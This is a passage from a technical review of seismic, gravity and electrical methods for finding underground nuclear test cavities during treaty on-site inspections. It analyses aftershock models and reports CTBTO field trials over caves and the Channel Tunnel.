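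A second and third array reduce these errors. Each array gives a distance to the source, so the analyst can draw a circle of that radius around it and see where the circles cross. If the circles do not meet at a point, the assumed speeds are probably wrong, or the source is deep. Häfner and colleagues expect a full network to locate an aftershock to within a few hundred metres, which fits the errors in this example.

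### How quickly the aftershocks fade

Ford and Labak, in *An Explosion Aftershock Model with Application to On-Site Inspection*, worked out how many aftershocks a team should expect. They combined two rules that seismologists have long used for earthquakes, Omori's law for the decline over time and the Gutenberg-Richter law for the ratio of small events to large ones:

$$\lambda = 10^{\,a + b\,\Delta M}\; t^{-p}$$

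Here $\lambda$ is the number of aftershocks per day, $t$ is the time in days since the explosion, and $\Delta M$ is how far below the explosion's magnitude the count extends. The constant $a$ sets the overall number. If $b$ is 1, there are ten times as many aftershocks for each unit decrease in magnitude. A larger $p$ means the number of aftershocks per day falls faster.

Ford and Labak could find only three explosions with good enough data. Benham, a 1,150-kiloton nuclear test in 1968, was in fairly strong volcanic rock in Nevada. The Non-Proliferation Experiment of 1993 was a one-kiloton chemical explosion in weaker Nevada rock. The Soviet Union set off a 35-kiloton device in granite at Balapan in 1989. For comparison, they include a model of southern California earthquakes. The table gives the daily number of aftershocks within five magnitude units of the main event, calculated from their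 constants. For a magnitude 4 explosion, about the size of the chemical one, that means aftershocks down to magnitude −1.

| Main event | $p$ | Day 1 | Day 9 | Day 30 | Day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion in granite (Balapan) | 1.06 | 340 | 33 | 9 | 4 |
| Explosion in strong volcanic rock (Nevada) | 1.36 | 260 | 13 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Explosion in weaker volcanic rock (Nevada) | 1.53 | 130 | 4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
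| Earthquake (southern California) | 1.08 | 760 | 71 | 19 | 9 |

If a state requested an inspection on the day of the explosion, inspectors would start work by day 9 at the latest. In Nevada's stronger rock, about 390 of these aftershocks would occur between day 1 and day 9, and only about 110 in the remaining 20 days of the initial period, so most would be over before the team had its network running. The delay matters most in weak rock, where there are fewer aftershocks and they die away faster.

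A more sensitive network makes up for some of the loss. Counting aftershocks down to magnitude −2 instead of −1 raises the totals for explosions ten- to thirteenfold. Ford and Labak conclude that a month after a magnitude 5 explosion in hard rock, an array several kilometres away could still record tens of aftershocks a day.

Joswig expects far fewer aftershocks, probably no more than one or a few a day in the initial period. The difference may be due to the size of the explosion. Nobody needs an aftershock network to find a magnitude 5 explosion in a region with no other earthquakes, and the explosions that are hard to find are much smaller. For an explosion of magnitude 2.75, the size of the alleged Chinese test, the formula gives 19 aftershocks above magnitude −2 on day 9 in granite, but only about two in weak rock. A decoupled explosion damages the surrounding rock less, so it might well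 produce fewer aftershocks than the formula predicts.

These numbers are rough because the model extrapolates from three explosions, one of them over a megaton, to tests a thousand times smaller. The chemical explosion had so few aftershock counts that Ford and Labak had to add measurements from other explosions in similar rock. For Benham, they used only the first 15 days of data because a nearby magnitude 3.7 earthquake then set off more tremors.

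North Korea's tests show that the decline can also be much less orderly. *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation* (2021) counts more than 90 aftershocks at the test site since the fifth test, in September 2016. Activity was higher in 2021 than in 2019, although the sixth and latest test was in 2017. *Distinguishing the aftershock sequences of the DPRK5 and DPRK6 underground nuclear tests* (2021) considers whether the cavities and collapsing chimneys of neighbouring tests affect each other. Late aftershocks like these would help inspectors who arrived after months of diplomatic delay, but they followed large explosions, and no team could rely on them.

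### What aftershocks can identify

An underground explosion causes aftershocks when rock falls into the cavity it created and when the surrounding ground releases stress in small slips. These slips are physically much like small earthquakes, so it is difficult to tell from an aftershock alone that the original event was an explosion.

Seismologists can distinguish a nuclear explosion from its aftershocks by comparing P and S waves, the method NORSAR applied to the 2020 signal from China. *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks* (2017) used the ratio of P to S waves to separate North Korea's tests from their aftershocks. The aftershocks' ratios were tightly clustered, but according to the paper, other small events in the region, natural or man-made, may resemble the explosions more closely than the aftershocks do. The method can show that a later tremor was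 not another nuclear test, but inspectors need to know whether the tremor followed one, which the method cannot show.

The number of aftershocks is more informative. A 2010 study by Ford and Walter, cited by Ford and Labak, found that explosions have fewer and smaller aftershocks than earthquakes of similar size. A magnitude 4 event with hardly any aftershocks would look suspicious. But in the table, the explosion in granite has nearly half as many aftershocks as the average Californian earthquake, and individual earthquakes can differ from that average by more than a factor of two. An inspection team would also have missed the first days, when the counts are highest and the comparison is most reliable.

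The rate at which aftershocks decline does not establish whether an explosion caused them either. Ford and Labak report that the aftershocks of a deliberately collapsed mine in Michigan declined with a $p$ of 1.3, close to Benham's 1.36. Tremors in gold mines gave values near 1, as did the explosion at Balapan. A state accused of testing could plausibly blame a mine collapse, and the aftershocks would not disprove the claim.

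The strongest evidence from North Korea is that *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation*, which searched records back to January 2009, found no natural earthquakes at the test site that its method could detect. In such a place, a cluster of small tremors is hard to explain except by an explosion. Kitov used the same kind of matching on the data from June 2020. In *Remote monitoring of weak aftershock activity with waveform cross correlation* (2016), this matching revealed an aftershock of about magnitude 2 within a few kilometres of the fifth test, which routine processing would have missed. But the method only works where earlier events provide a template, and inspectors will often be in places without one.

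Aftershocks are more useful for showing where to look, though they can occur some way from the explosion. Ford and Labak found that their number falls with distance $r$ roughly as $r^{-2.3}$ at Benham and $r^{-2.2}$ at Balapan. If that pattern starts 750 metres from the shot point, as it seems to at Benham, half of the aftershocks there were within 1.3 kilometres and a tenth were more than 4.5 kilometres away. Benham was a very large explosion, and a small test would presumably produce a tighter cluster. Even so, an inspector should treat a single well-located aftershock as a sign of the general area to search. A cluster would justify sending people to sample the soil gas.

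### Whether a cavity rings

The treaty lists "resonance seismometry" but does not define it. Twenty years after the negotiations, Schneider, Esterhazy and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Seismic resonances of spherical acoustic cavities* that the term still lacked a proper definition. Literally, it means searching for cavities that resonate when seismic waves hit them. In practice, researchers also apply it to other methods that use waves from earthquakes, traffic or wind to find disturbed rock. The CTBTO also includes active methods under the term.

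A cavity can ring because it traps sound. When a seismic wave reaches the cavity wall, part of it reflects back into the rock and part enters the gas or water inside, where it bounces between the walls, losing some energy to the rock each time. Esterhazy, Schneider and colleagues (2017), in *Insights into the Modeling of Seismic Waves*, simulated this for a water-filled cavity 60 metres wide. They report that about three-quarters of the wave's energy was reflected each time it hit the wall and a quarter passed through, but the densities and speeds they used give those figures for the wave's amplitude. The share of energy that passes through is about 43 percent, so the ringing in a water-filled cavity dies away within a few bounces.

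As in an organ pipe, the frequency depends on the size of the space and the speed of sound in it. For a sphere with rigid walls, Schneider and colleagues give

$$f = \frac{x\,v}{2\pi R}$$

where $v$ is the speed of sound inside, $R$ is the radius and $x$ is a number that depends on the pattern of vibration. The lowest value of $x$ is about 2.08. Schneider and colleagues take $v$ as 300 metres a second for gas and 1,400 for water. The one-kiloton example cavity, with a radius of 15.3 metres, would then ring at 6.5 hertz (cycles per second) if it held gas and at about 30 hertz if it held water. A hard-rock cavity with a radius of 8.5 metres would ring at 12 or 55 hertz. Finding a single frequency would therefore leave the cavity's size uncertain, because a peak at 6.5 hertz could also come from a water-filled cavity with a radius of 71 metres. The higher notes do not help, since their frequencies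 all change in the same proportion.

The filling also determines how easy the ringing is to detect. Gas is so much lighter than rock that almost no sound escapes through the wall. In the model, the vibration inside a gas-filled cavity was about 100,000 times as strong as the vibration outside. The sound that reaches the rock is a very faint, very pure tone, which may stand out only in long recordings. Friction in the gas weakens it further, and it almost disappears above 20 hertz. A water-filled cavity produces stronger echoes in the rock, but they fade quickly and spread over a broad range of frequencies, so they are easily confused with ordinary variation in the ground.

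Both cases assume a smooth, round and otherwise empty cavity, but most real ones have collapsed. In *Possibilities to Identify Cavity due to UNE Using Seismic Wave Fields*, Kristek, Kristekova and colleagues built 48 computer models of the ground after explosions of one and ten kilotons in four kinds of rock. In all but rock salt, the cavity collapses into a chimney full of rubble, with an open void only at the top. After a one-kiloton explosion 180 metres down, this void is about 10 metres high in volcanic tuff and 5 metres in granite. Such a small void leaves little to resonate, and the rubble scatters and absorbs sound. Whether the void contained gas, water or nothing made only a modest difference to the simulated recordings. The difference was clearer in rock salt, where the whole cavity stayed open.

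The models gave more encouraging results for finding the disturbed ground as a whole. When waves from a distant earthquake passed through it, the typical frequency of the shaking changed above the cavity, and a map of that change showed the cavity's position. Records of a single nearby aftershock were much less useful, because an aftershock sends out more energy in some directions than in others, which hid the cavity's effect. The models used 6,400 receivers spaced 10 metres apart, a large advantage over any inspection.

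Kristek and colleagues also simulated ambient noise, the constant faint shaking from wind, waves and people. Their computers could produce only four and a half minutes of it at a time, whereas a real analysis would use at least several tens of minutes. They compensated by comparing the simulated noise with noise from an identical model without an explosion. Inspectors would never have such a baseline for comparison. In a summary of the work, Kristek says noise can reveal a cavity, "at least for relatively shallow cavities".

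### Trials over known cavities

The best-documented success is at Felsőpetény in northern Hungary, where clay miners discovered a natural cavern. It is 28 to 30 metres wide and 25 to 28 metres high, about the size of the example cavity, but its roof is only 70 metres down. In September 2019, a CTBTO field team recorded ambient noise for almost seven days at 55 points about 50 metres apart. *Detection of the deep cavern at the Felsőpetény, Hungary site* (Kristekova, Kristek and colleagues, 2020) analyses the recordings.

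They added up the strength of the noise across a range of frequencies at each point and mapped the totals, rather than looking for a single tone. They chose six hours on a Saturday evening to avoid disturbance from daytime activity, and discarded faulty stations and stretches with obvious man-made noise. Between 5 and 30 hertz, the horizontal shaking was strongest directly above the centre of the cavern. It was still stronger there, though less distinctly, when they left out the station right above the centre.

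Some details make the result less secure. When the frequency range began at 2 hertz instead of 5, the strongest point moved about 60 metres to the south-east. The vertical shaking showed no sign of the cavern, and Kristekova and colleagues could not explain why. They also chose the frequency range after looking at the data, and they already knew where the cavern was, which an inspection team would not.

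Kristekova, Kristek and Moczo (2025), in *Analysis of Seismic Ambient Noise for Resonance Seismometry OSI Technique*, have since applied the method to three more sites. One is the site of a nuclear test, Tiny Tot, about 111 metres deep in Nevada. They used noise recorded during later experiments nearby, but many of the receivers had malfunctioned or picked up so much interference that their data were unusable. The other two are the Alpine caves and the Channel Tunnel, where CTBTO also tried gravity and electrical methods. They conclude that the method has the potential to locate cavities, and it is now part of the draft procedure for resonance seismometry. They advise future survey teams to check that all their instruments record the same noise in the same place, take measurements in similar conditions and keep staff from disturbing the ground, which suggests that the measurements are easily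 disrupted.

Other trials have gone less well. Mellors, Matzel and Sweeney (2015), in *Using Passive Seismic Methods to Detect Underground Cavities*, placed eight sensitive seismometers around the site of a known nuclear explosion in Nevada. They saw no clear sign of resonance in the cavity or chimney when they studied the site's response to nearby and distant earthquakes.

At Kylylahti, a working mine in Finland, a Finnish team recorded for 34 days along two lines, one of which crossed a system of tunnels. The recordings contained the sharp peaks expected from a resonating cavity, but *Resonance Seismometry* (Schneider, Esterhazy and colleagues, 2017) showed from how the peaks came and went that people or machines were causing them. Along one stretch of about 100 metres, a surface wave disappeared from the data, and the paper suggests that something underground may have blocked it. This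 could be a useful clue, although it is a different effect from resonance.

Nobody in these trials has clearly recorded a cavity ringing at the frequency that theory predicts, although eight seismometers are very few and a busy mine is a bad place to look for faint tones. The formula gives about 7 hertz for the Hungarian cavern, which should appear as a narrow peak if the cavern is full of air. Kristekova and colleagues instead found a broad rise in shaking between 5 and 30 hertz. Cracked rock above the cavern might produce the same effect, since loose ground shakes more than solid ground. An explosion also leaves cracked rock above its cavity, so a method that responds to cracked rock might still be useful to an inspector. It would give more false alarms than one that recorded true ringing, however, because old mines and natural faults also leave cracked rock.

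Depth is also a problem for the noise method. The cavity left by a one-kiloton explosion at 200 metres would be nearly three times as deep as the Hungarian one, and probably full of rubble. Covering one square kilometre at the Hungarian spacing would take about 400 stations, though inspectors could move a few instruments from point to point. Schneider, Kolínský and Bokelmann (2021), in *Finite-frequency effects for imaging underground cavities*, find it surprising that cavities have always been so difficult to detect, since few things underground contrast more strongly with the surrounding rock. The likely reason is that cavities are small compared with the seismic wavelength. At 10 hertz, a P wave in hard rock has a wavelength of 400 metres, and an object 30 metres across barely disturbs it.

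### Making the waves on purpose

In an active survey, inspectors get around this by producing shorter waves. They drop a weight, swing a sledgehammer or use a vibrating machine, and a line of receivers on the surface records the returning waves. At 100 hertz, the P wave in the same rock is only 40 metres long and the S wave 23 metres. By a common rule of thumb, a survey can separate features a quarter of a wavelength apart, or 10 metres for P waves and 6 metres for S waves. Koivisto, Rowlands and colleagues, at the CTBTO, think active surveys may offer the finest resolution at depth of all the geophysical methods.

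A reflection survey records echoes. A P wave takes a tenth of a second to reach a void 200 metres down and return, and the arrival times along the line show the depth and shape of the reflecting surface. S waves cannot travel through gas or water, so an open cavity reflects them completely, but the ground absorbs their high frequencies quickly, which limits the depth a detailed survey can reach.

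*S-wave reflection imaging of a tectonically determined cavern* (Labak, Kovacs and Hegedus, 2020) describes a survey at Felsőpetény that used a vibrator to produce S waves from 5 to 200 hertz. The survey reached a maximum depth of 250 metres and, together with electrical measurements, gave a clear picture of the fractured rock around the cavern. Finding fractures also helps inspectors choose where to sample, because radioactive gas can rise through them. A range of 250 metres would be enough for the example explosion at 200 metres, but far too little for one like Salut, at 608 metres.

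A refraction survey uses waves that travel down into faster rock, run along it and come back up. It gives less detail but can cover more ground. In fan shooting, a type of refraction survey, the team sets off a source at one point and places receivers along an arc at equal distances from it. In uniform rock, the waves would reach every receiver at the same time. A wave that crosses 30 metres of rubble at half its normal speed arrives 7.5 milliseconds late, which modern equipment can easily measure. However, the waves have to go deep enough to pass through the rubble, and soft soil near the surface can cause a similar delay. CTBTO suggests using fan shooting to find likely targets and then reflection surveys to examine them.

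Active surveys take a lot of work. *Results of 2022 and 2023 OSI Field Tests for Seismic Techniques*, by Koivisto, Brodic and colleagues, describes a 600-metre line in the Austrian Alps in 2022, where the team laid out 241 receivers and struck the ground seven or eight times at each of 172 points. Covering one square kilometre this way, with lines 50 metres apart, would take 21 kilometres of line and about 6,000 source points. At one blow every ten seconds, the roughly 45,000 blows would take 125 hours, or about 16 working days, not counting the time to move the equipment.

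A team could survey at most a square kilometre or two this thoroughly in the month or so of the continuation period. CTBTO has been developing procedures for up to 800 self-contained receivers, which need no cables. At a spacing of 2.5 metres, 800 receivers would cover 2 kilometres of line at once, but the team would still have to move them about ten times for each square kilometre.

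## Gravity and electrical surveys tested over an Alpine cave and the Channel Tunnel

A gravity survey takes much less equipment than an active seismic survey. One person can carry the instrument from point to point without having to shake the ground. Electrical surveys need cables and metal stakes, but they can show differences in moisture that a gravimeter would miss. The CTBTO tested both methods over real voids in 2022 and 2023, at a cave system in the Austrian Alps and above the Channel Tunnel. The crews knew where the voids were, so the tests show what the instruments can detect but not whether inspectors could find an unknown cavity, which would be harder.

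### Measuring a few billionths of the Earth's gravity

A field gravimeter is a very sensitive spring balance. In the Scintrex CG-5 and CG-6, the two models the CTBTO has tested, a quartz spring holds up a small weight. Where gravity is stronger, the weight sinks slightly, and the instrument measures the electrical force needed to lift it back. This method gives only differences in gravity, so surveyors have to compare every point with a base station.

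Most of those differences have nothing to do with cavities. *Development of an OSI Software Package for Gravitational Field Mapping Data Processing* describes a program that Sampietro, Capponi and colleagues wrote for CTBTO to remove the other effects. Some of these change with time. The spring slowly stretches, so the surveyor goes back to the base station about once an hour and subtracts the drift. The Moon and the Sun can change gravity by as much as 300 microgals within a day, but astronomers can predict this tide very accurately. A rise of 10 hectopascals in air pressure, common when the weather changes, lowers the reading by 3 or 4 microgals.

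Height matters more, because gravity weakens by about 309 microgals for each metre a surveyor climbs away from the Earth's centre. The pull of the extra rock underfoot offsets part of this, about 105 microgals per metre in rock of 2,500 kilograms per cubic metre. Gravity is therefore about 2,000 microgals lower at a point 10 metres uphill from the base station. The program corrects for both effects, but the surveyor has to supply the height, and a 5-centimetre mistake leaves an error of about 10 microgals. Satellite positioning can measure height more accurately than that in the open, but often not under trees, as surveyors looking for caves in Bulgaria found, according to GIM International's *Multi-sensor Cave Detection in Bulgaria* (2016).

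Mountains add a further difficulty because the surrounding terrain also pulls on the gravimeter's weight. For example, a rocky knoll of a million tonnes whose centre is 200 metres away and 50 metres higher than the gravimeter pulls the weight slightly upward and lowers the reading by 38 microgals. A valley also lowers the reading, because the rock that would have pulled downward is missing. Sampietro and colleagues correct for this by dividing the terrain into prisms and adding up their pull, which requires a good elevation map and the right rock density. If the assumed density is 2 percent too high, the difference in correction between two points 100 metres apart in height is off by 210 microgals.

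The CG-5 displays gravity to the nearest microgal, and under good conditions repeat readings agree to within about 5 microgals. After corrections, a careful survey on gentle ground typically has errors of 5 to 10 microgals. In steep or wooded country the errors can easily be several times larger.

### The pull of a missing sphere

The signal from a round void is simple to calculate. Directly above it, gravity is lower by

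$$\Delta g = \frac{4}{3}\pi G\,\Delta\rho\,\frac{R^3}{z^2}$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $\Delta\rho$ is the difference in density between the rock and whatever fills the void, $R$ is the void's radius and $z$ is the depth of its centre. An air-filled void with a radius of 20 metres has a volume of 33,500 cubic metres. In rock of 2,500 kilograms per cubic metre, about 84,000 tonnes are missing. At a depth of 100 metres this lowers gravity by 56 microgals, which a good survey should detect. At 300 metres the figure is 6 microgals, about the size of the errors. Water in the void would reduce the difference in density to 1,500 and the signal at 100 metres to 34 microgals.

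A deeper void also produces a wider signal. The signal falls to half its peak at a horizontal distance of 0.77 times the depth, so the dip in gravity at half its peak is about 150 metres wide for the shallower void and 460 metres wide for the deeper one. The surveyor can estimate the depth from the width, then calculate the missing mass from the depth and the size of the dip. But a broad, shallow patch of light sediment can produce exactly the same dip as a deep void. A 75-metre grid, fine enough to catch the shallower void, has about 180 points per square kilometre. At ten minutes a point, the readings alone would take 30 hours.

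Caves and tunnels suit this calculation better than explosion cavities do, because water or miners have removed the rock. If the rock displaced by an explosion formed an even shell around the cavity and stayed entirely below the surveyor, gravity at the surface would not change, because a sphere's pull on anything outside it depends only on its total mass and the position of its centre. Real shells are uneven, and when the roof collapses, the empty space moves up towards the gravimeter, so some signal should remain. Still, a gravimeter that detects a cave might miss an explosion cavity of the same size and depth.

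Rizzello, Koivisto and colleagues (2025), in *Development of OSI Forward Modelling Capacity for Non-Seismic Geophysical Techniques*, built 358 models of the ground after an explosion. They started from a one-kiloton explosion in alluvium and varied the depth from 100 to 500 metres, with cavities between about 11 and 45 metres in radius. Most of the models include three shells of damaged, more porous rock, and some include a chimney or an open void at its top. For a cavity with its shells, the gravity signal ranged from 80 to 470 microgals. They nevertheless judged the method unsuitable for this case because the signals were "very low".

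This verdict is surprising, since a gravimeter can easily measure 80 microgals. Rizzello and colleagues may mean that a gentle dip hundreds of metres wide is hard to tell from ordinary changes in the geology. The simulated signals may also be too strong, because all three shells are lighter than undisturbed rock, while a real explosion would have pushed the missing material somewhere nearby. They were only slightly more hopeful about chimneys, which gravity could perhaps reveal.

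### At the edge of a closed site

Suppose the inspected state closes a square of 4 square kilometres, the most the treaty allows for one site, with the 20-metre void at its centre, 100 metres down. The nearest point an inspector can reach is on the boundary, 1 kilometre away horizontally. At a horizontal distance $x$, the formula becomes

$$\Delta g(x) = \frac{4}{3}\pi G\,\Delta\rho R^3\,\frac{z}{(x^2+z^2)^{3/2}}$$

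For $x$ = 1,000 metres, this gives 0.055 microgals, about a thousandth of the signal directly overhead. At ten times the distance, the pull is a hundred times weaker, and most of it acts sideways, which the gravimeter does not measure. Lifting the instrument by a fifth of a millimetre would change the reading as much. A better gravimeter would not help, because no one could correct for the tides, terrain and weather that precisely.

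The void would need a radius of about 90 metres to produce even 5 microgals at the boundary, and its roof would then be within 10 metres of the surface. The 20-metre void would produce 5 microgals only if its centre were within 200 metres of the boundary, so 64 percent of the closed square, whose boundary the state draws, would be out of reach.

### Sending current into the ground

For electrical resistivity tomography, a crew hammers a row of metal stakes into the ground as electrodes and connects them to a cable. Two electrodes pass a current through the ground while two others measure the voltage it produces. From the current, the voltage and the electrode spacing, the instrument calculates an "apparent resistivity", the resistivity of uniform ground that would give the same reading. It repeats the measurement thousands of times with different sets of four electrodes. A computer then adjusts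 a model cross-section of the ground until the model reproduces the readings. Many cross-sections fit about equally well, and the software usually selects a smooth one, so a sharp-edged cave appears as a blurred patch.

Air does not conduct, so current flows around a dry void and the void appears as a patch of high resistivity. A water-filled void usually conducts better than the surrounding rock and appears as a patch of low resistivity. The effect on the readings is small. If the current flows evenly through the ground, a dry spherical void raises the apparent resistivity above it by a fraction of about

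$$\left(\frac{R}{z}\right)^3$$

A perfectly conducting sphere lowers it by twice that fraction. For the 20-metre void at 100 metres, the changes are 0.8 and 1.6 percent. One kilometre away, at the edge of the closed site, the dry void causes a change of about 8 parts in a million. Real surveys use many electrode positions, some of which respond more strongly, but a compact deep void is hard to detect because the changes are so small.

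The damaged rock around the cavity is a bigger target, and its resistivity depends mainly on water. Rizzello and colleagues calculated it with Archie's law, a standard formula in the oil industry:

$$\rho_{\text{rock}} = a\,\phi^{-m}\,s_w^{-n}\,\rho_w$$

Here $\rho_{\text{rock}}$ and $\rho_w$ are the resistivities of the rock and of the water in its pores, $\phi$ is the share of the rock's volume that is pore space, and $s_w$ is the share of that space filled with water. The constants $a$, $m$ and $n$ vary from rock to rock, with $m$ and $n$ often close to 2. If both are 2, rubble with 20 percent pore space conducts 16 times as well as solid rock with 5 percent when both are full of water. If the solid rock stays full but the rubble's pores are only a quarter full, the two conduct equally well and an electrical survey cannot tell them apart. If the rubble is drier still, it resists the current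 more than the solid rock does. An inspector who does not know where the water table is therefore cannot say in advance whether to look for high or low resistivity.

In the simulations, a cavity with its damaged shells changed the apparent resistivities by 2 to 13 percent, and a chimney changed them by 4.5 to 19.5 percent. Rizzello and colleagues found resistivity tomography "generally useful" and got better results from shorter lines of electrodes.

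However, a short line of electrodes cannot survey deep ground. For the common electrode arrangements, readings are most sensitive at a depth of roughly 17 to 20 percent of the distance between the outermost electrodes. Surveying at a depth of 200 metres therefore takes a line of 1,000 to 1,200 metres, and only the middle of the line reaches that depth. Wider electrode spacing also lowers the resolution. A team needs a long, fairly straight strip of accessible ground, which may be difficult to find in mountains or around closed sites.

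Electromagnetic surveys don't require stakes in the ground. In the frequency-domain method, one person carries a coil with an alternating current running through it, and another carries a receiving coil a fixed distance away. The first coil's changing magnetic field drives small currents in conductive ground, and the second coil picks up the weak magnetic field these currents produce. Lower frequencies and wider spacing reach deeper. The method works well for finding conductive material in non-conductive ground. It can barely detect an air-filled cave in dry rock, because hardly any current flows in either. Rizzello and colleagues called the method "very difficult for dry rocks", though large damaged zones in wet rock might be perceptible.

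They also modelled a time-domain version, in which the crew switches off the current in a loop of wire and records how the currents in the ground die away. It worked best for horizontal tunnels dug into a hillside, which it could detect in every case they tried. For vertical shafts, the steel casing dominated the response. That signal could be useful evidence, but only if the state had left the casing in the ground.

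### Natural currents over old test cavities

American scientists were testing electrical methods for on-site inspections long before the negotiations in Geneva. *E-field-ratio telluric techniques applied to cavity detection for OSI operations*, a report from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the early 1980s, describes two trial surveys at the Nevada Test Site. The scientists were thinking of an inspection in the Soviet Union, where a team might have to travel light. Their method needed no power source because it used telluric currents, the weak natural currents that electrical activity in the atmosphere drives through the ground. These currents vary constantly, so the surveyor measures the voltage across neighbouring stretches of ground at the same moment and takes the ratio. A change in the ratio from one place to the next reflects a change in the ground.

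The cavities were probably a few tens of metres across and less than 300 metres deep. At both sites, the ground resisted current more strongly where the scientists expected the cavity, even on a line that did not pass directly over it. They considered this strong evidence that the method could detect cavities and chimneys, though they had not established its limits. The cube law above suggests that the signal came mostly from chimneys and dried-out, broken rock, because a bare cavity 20 metres in radius and 300 metres down would change the apparent resistivity by only 0.03 percent. This would also fit a signal that extends well to the side of the cavity. With only two surveys, both over known test locations, the scientists could not tell how often natural ground would produce a similar anomaly.

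### The caves at Rotmoos

CTBTO carried out its 2022 test from 5 to 16 September at Rotmoos, near Mariazell in the Austrian province of Styria. The limestone there contains natural voids 5 to 15 metres across. CTBTO's team puts their depth at 40 to 350 metres, while Kristekova and colleagues, who analysed the seismic noise, put it at 60 to 450 metres. Until then, CTBTO staff had dealt with mountain inspections only in theoretical exercises, according to *On-Site Inspection in a Mountainous Environment* (Gaya-Pique, Koivisto and colleagues, 2023). The 2023 test, held from 8 to 19 May on a farm at Folkestone in south-east England, was meant to complement the Alpine test on easier ground. *Results of 2022 and 2023 OSI Field Tests for Non-Seismic Geophysical Techniques* (Gaya-Pique, Motschka and colleagues) describes the gravity and electrical layouts, and Koivisto and colleagues describe the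 seismic ones.

| | Rotmoos, 2022 | Channel Tunnel, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Limestone voids 5 to 15 m across, 40 to 350 m deep | Two rail tunnels 7.6 m across, 90 m deep in chalk marl |
| Gravity | One 205 m line, with a point every 5 m | One 940 m line, with a point every 20 m |
| Resistivity tomography | Lines of 630 m and 315 m, 64 electrodes each | Lines of 1,016 m and 635 m, 128 electrodes each |
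| Frequency-domain electromagnetics | One 480 m line, coils 100 m apart | Not used |
| Active seismic | Lines of 600 m and 575 m, with weight drops and a sledgehammer | Two lines of 412.5 m, with a vibrator |
| Passive seismic | Lines of 1,010 m and 777 m, mostly for 3 to 7 days | One 940 m line, for 5 to 9 days |

The three survey profiles at Rotmoos crossed the cave system. The crew tried nearly every technique on Profile 1, only seismic methods on Profile 2 and only resistivity tomography on Profile 3. The CTBTO's annual report for 2022 (CTBTO, 2023) lists magnetic mapping among the techniques tested there, but Gaya-Pique and colleagues do not include it in their results. Air and limestone are both almost non-magnetic, so there would have been little for a magnetic survey to detect.

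Resistivity tomography produced the clearest sign of the caves. Gaya-Pique and colleagues saw patches of high resistivity on Profile 3, as expected from air-filled voids. They report "direct detection of some shallow caves" in their summary but label the same patches "possible shallow caves" on the cross-section, which is probably the fairer description. They report similar signatures on Profile 1.

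The deep caves were beyond the method's range. By the rule of thumb above, the 315-metre line was most sensitive down to about 60 metres and the 630-metre line to about 120, but some of the caves were 350 metres down. The strength of the signal also depends on a cave's shape. A long passage running across the line raises apparent resistivity by about $2(R/z)^2$, so a passage 15 metres wide and 40 metres down would raise it by 7 percent. An isolated round chamber of the same width and depth would raise it by less than 1 percent. Both figures are below the 10 percent error limit that the crew set for repeated readings. On Profile 3, the instrument recorded only 5,764 of the 6,777 planned readings.

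The electromagnetic survey used ten frequencies between 110 and 56,320 hertz, but Gaya-Pique and colleagues do not report that it detected any cave. The lack of a reported detection fits the simulations for dry rock.

The gravity survey went badly. The crew took 20 readings of 30 seconds each at every point with a CG-5 gravimeter and returned to the base station about once an hour, but they still had to discard 70 of the 205 metres as unusable. A long passage 100 metres down would produce a dip in gravity about 200 metres wide, so the remaining 135 metres could not have shown both sides of it. For a separate chamber 15 metres across, the sphere formula gives a dip of 18 microgals at a depth of 40 metres, 3 microgals at 100 metres and a quarter of a microgal at 350 metres. The crew could have hoped to detect only the shallowest chambers, and only with an excellent terrain correction.

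Gaya-Pique and colleagues blame the site's "severe access limitations" for the test's difficulties in general. After the trial of the CG-5, they recommended testing a newer gravimeter. Koivisto, Gaya-Pique and colleagues (2023), in *Advances in development of OSI geophysical techniques for mountainous environments*, report that CTBTO was developing a new procedure for gravity surveys as a result. They also conclude from the recent work that the full range of geophysical techniques can be applied in mountains. This is too generous for gravity, because although the crew took the measurements, a third of the line was useless and the rest has not led to a reported detection.

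The seismic crew used CTBTO's own recorders for the first time in an active survey. A machine driven by compressed nitrogen struck the ground with a weight every 5 metres along Profile 1, and every 2.5 metres over the caves. An inspection team would not know where to add the extra blows, because it would not know where the caves were. Koivisto and colleagues saw "some indications" of a deeper cave in the reflected waves. They also estimated the speed of shear waves near the surface from how surface waves travelled, and found a possible sign of the shallow caves.

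Researchers also used the passive recordings to develop resonance seismometry. Häfner, Joswig and Walter (2025), in *Advancing the Onset-Delay-Method for Resonance Seismometry*, demonstrated a version based on changes in earthquake waves as they cross disturbed ground. It can now use small local events such as quarry blasts, so a team would not have to wait for a suitable earthquake. Häfner and colleagues designed the method to locate an explosion site to within a few metres, but one example event at Rotmoos is not enough to show that it can.

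### The tunnels at Folkestone

The Channel Tunnel was a much easier target because it runs for kilometres in a known direction through fairly uniform rock, below gentle farmland. In *Automated workflows for rapid understanding of ACT and RES imaging potential*, Brodic, Koivisto and Labak describe the goal as "known tunnel detection".

For a long horizontal tunnel, the reduction in gravity directly overhead is

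$$\Delta g = 2\pi G\,\Delta\rho\,\frac{R^2}{z}$$

The signal weakens in proportion to the tunnel's depth rather than the square of its depth, because a long stretch of even a deep tunnel is close enough to contribute. A tunnel with a radius of 3.8 metres, 90 metres down in chalk marl of about 2,200 kilograms per cubic metre, gives 15 microgals. The two rail tunnels are only 30 metres apart, much less than their depth, so their signals merge into a single dip of about 29 microgals. A service tunnel 4.8 metres across runs between them and adds another 6 microgals. Tracks, cables and other equipment would reduce the total slightly. The survey crew should therefore have seen a dip of roughly 30 to 35 microgals, about 180 metres wide at half its maximum strength.

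The crew used the newer CG-6 and took three 30-second readings at each of 47 points, spaced 20 metres apart. About nine points would fall within the central part of the dip. The line was also long enough to measure gravity away from the tunnels, whose effect drops to about 1 microgal at 470 metres, half the line's length.

Gaya-Pique and colleagues found an anomaly "consistent with the Channel Tunnel target". The result is believable because the expected signal is at least three times the usual error of a careful survey. They describe a match in the anomaly's position, but a match with the calculated 30 to 35 microgals would be stronger evidence. A layer of soft ground near the surface could cause a dip in gravity in the same place, but it would be unlikely to match the dip expected from the tunnels in both size and width. CTBTO bought a new gravimeter after the test, and Sampietro and colleagues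 wrote their program with the CG-6 gravimeter in mind.

The result is little guide to whether a gravity survey could detect a cavity 200 metres down. At that depth the tunnels would still produce about 13 microgals, but the one-kiloton example cavity would produce only 5.5, even before allowing for the rock pushed outward. The cavity's signal is also confined to one spot, so a single survey line could miss it, whereas any line across the Channel Tunnel's route must cross the tunnels.

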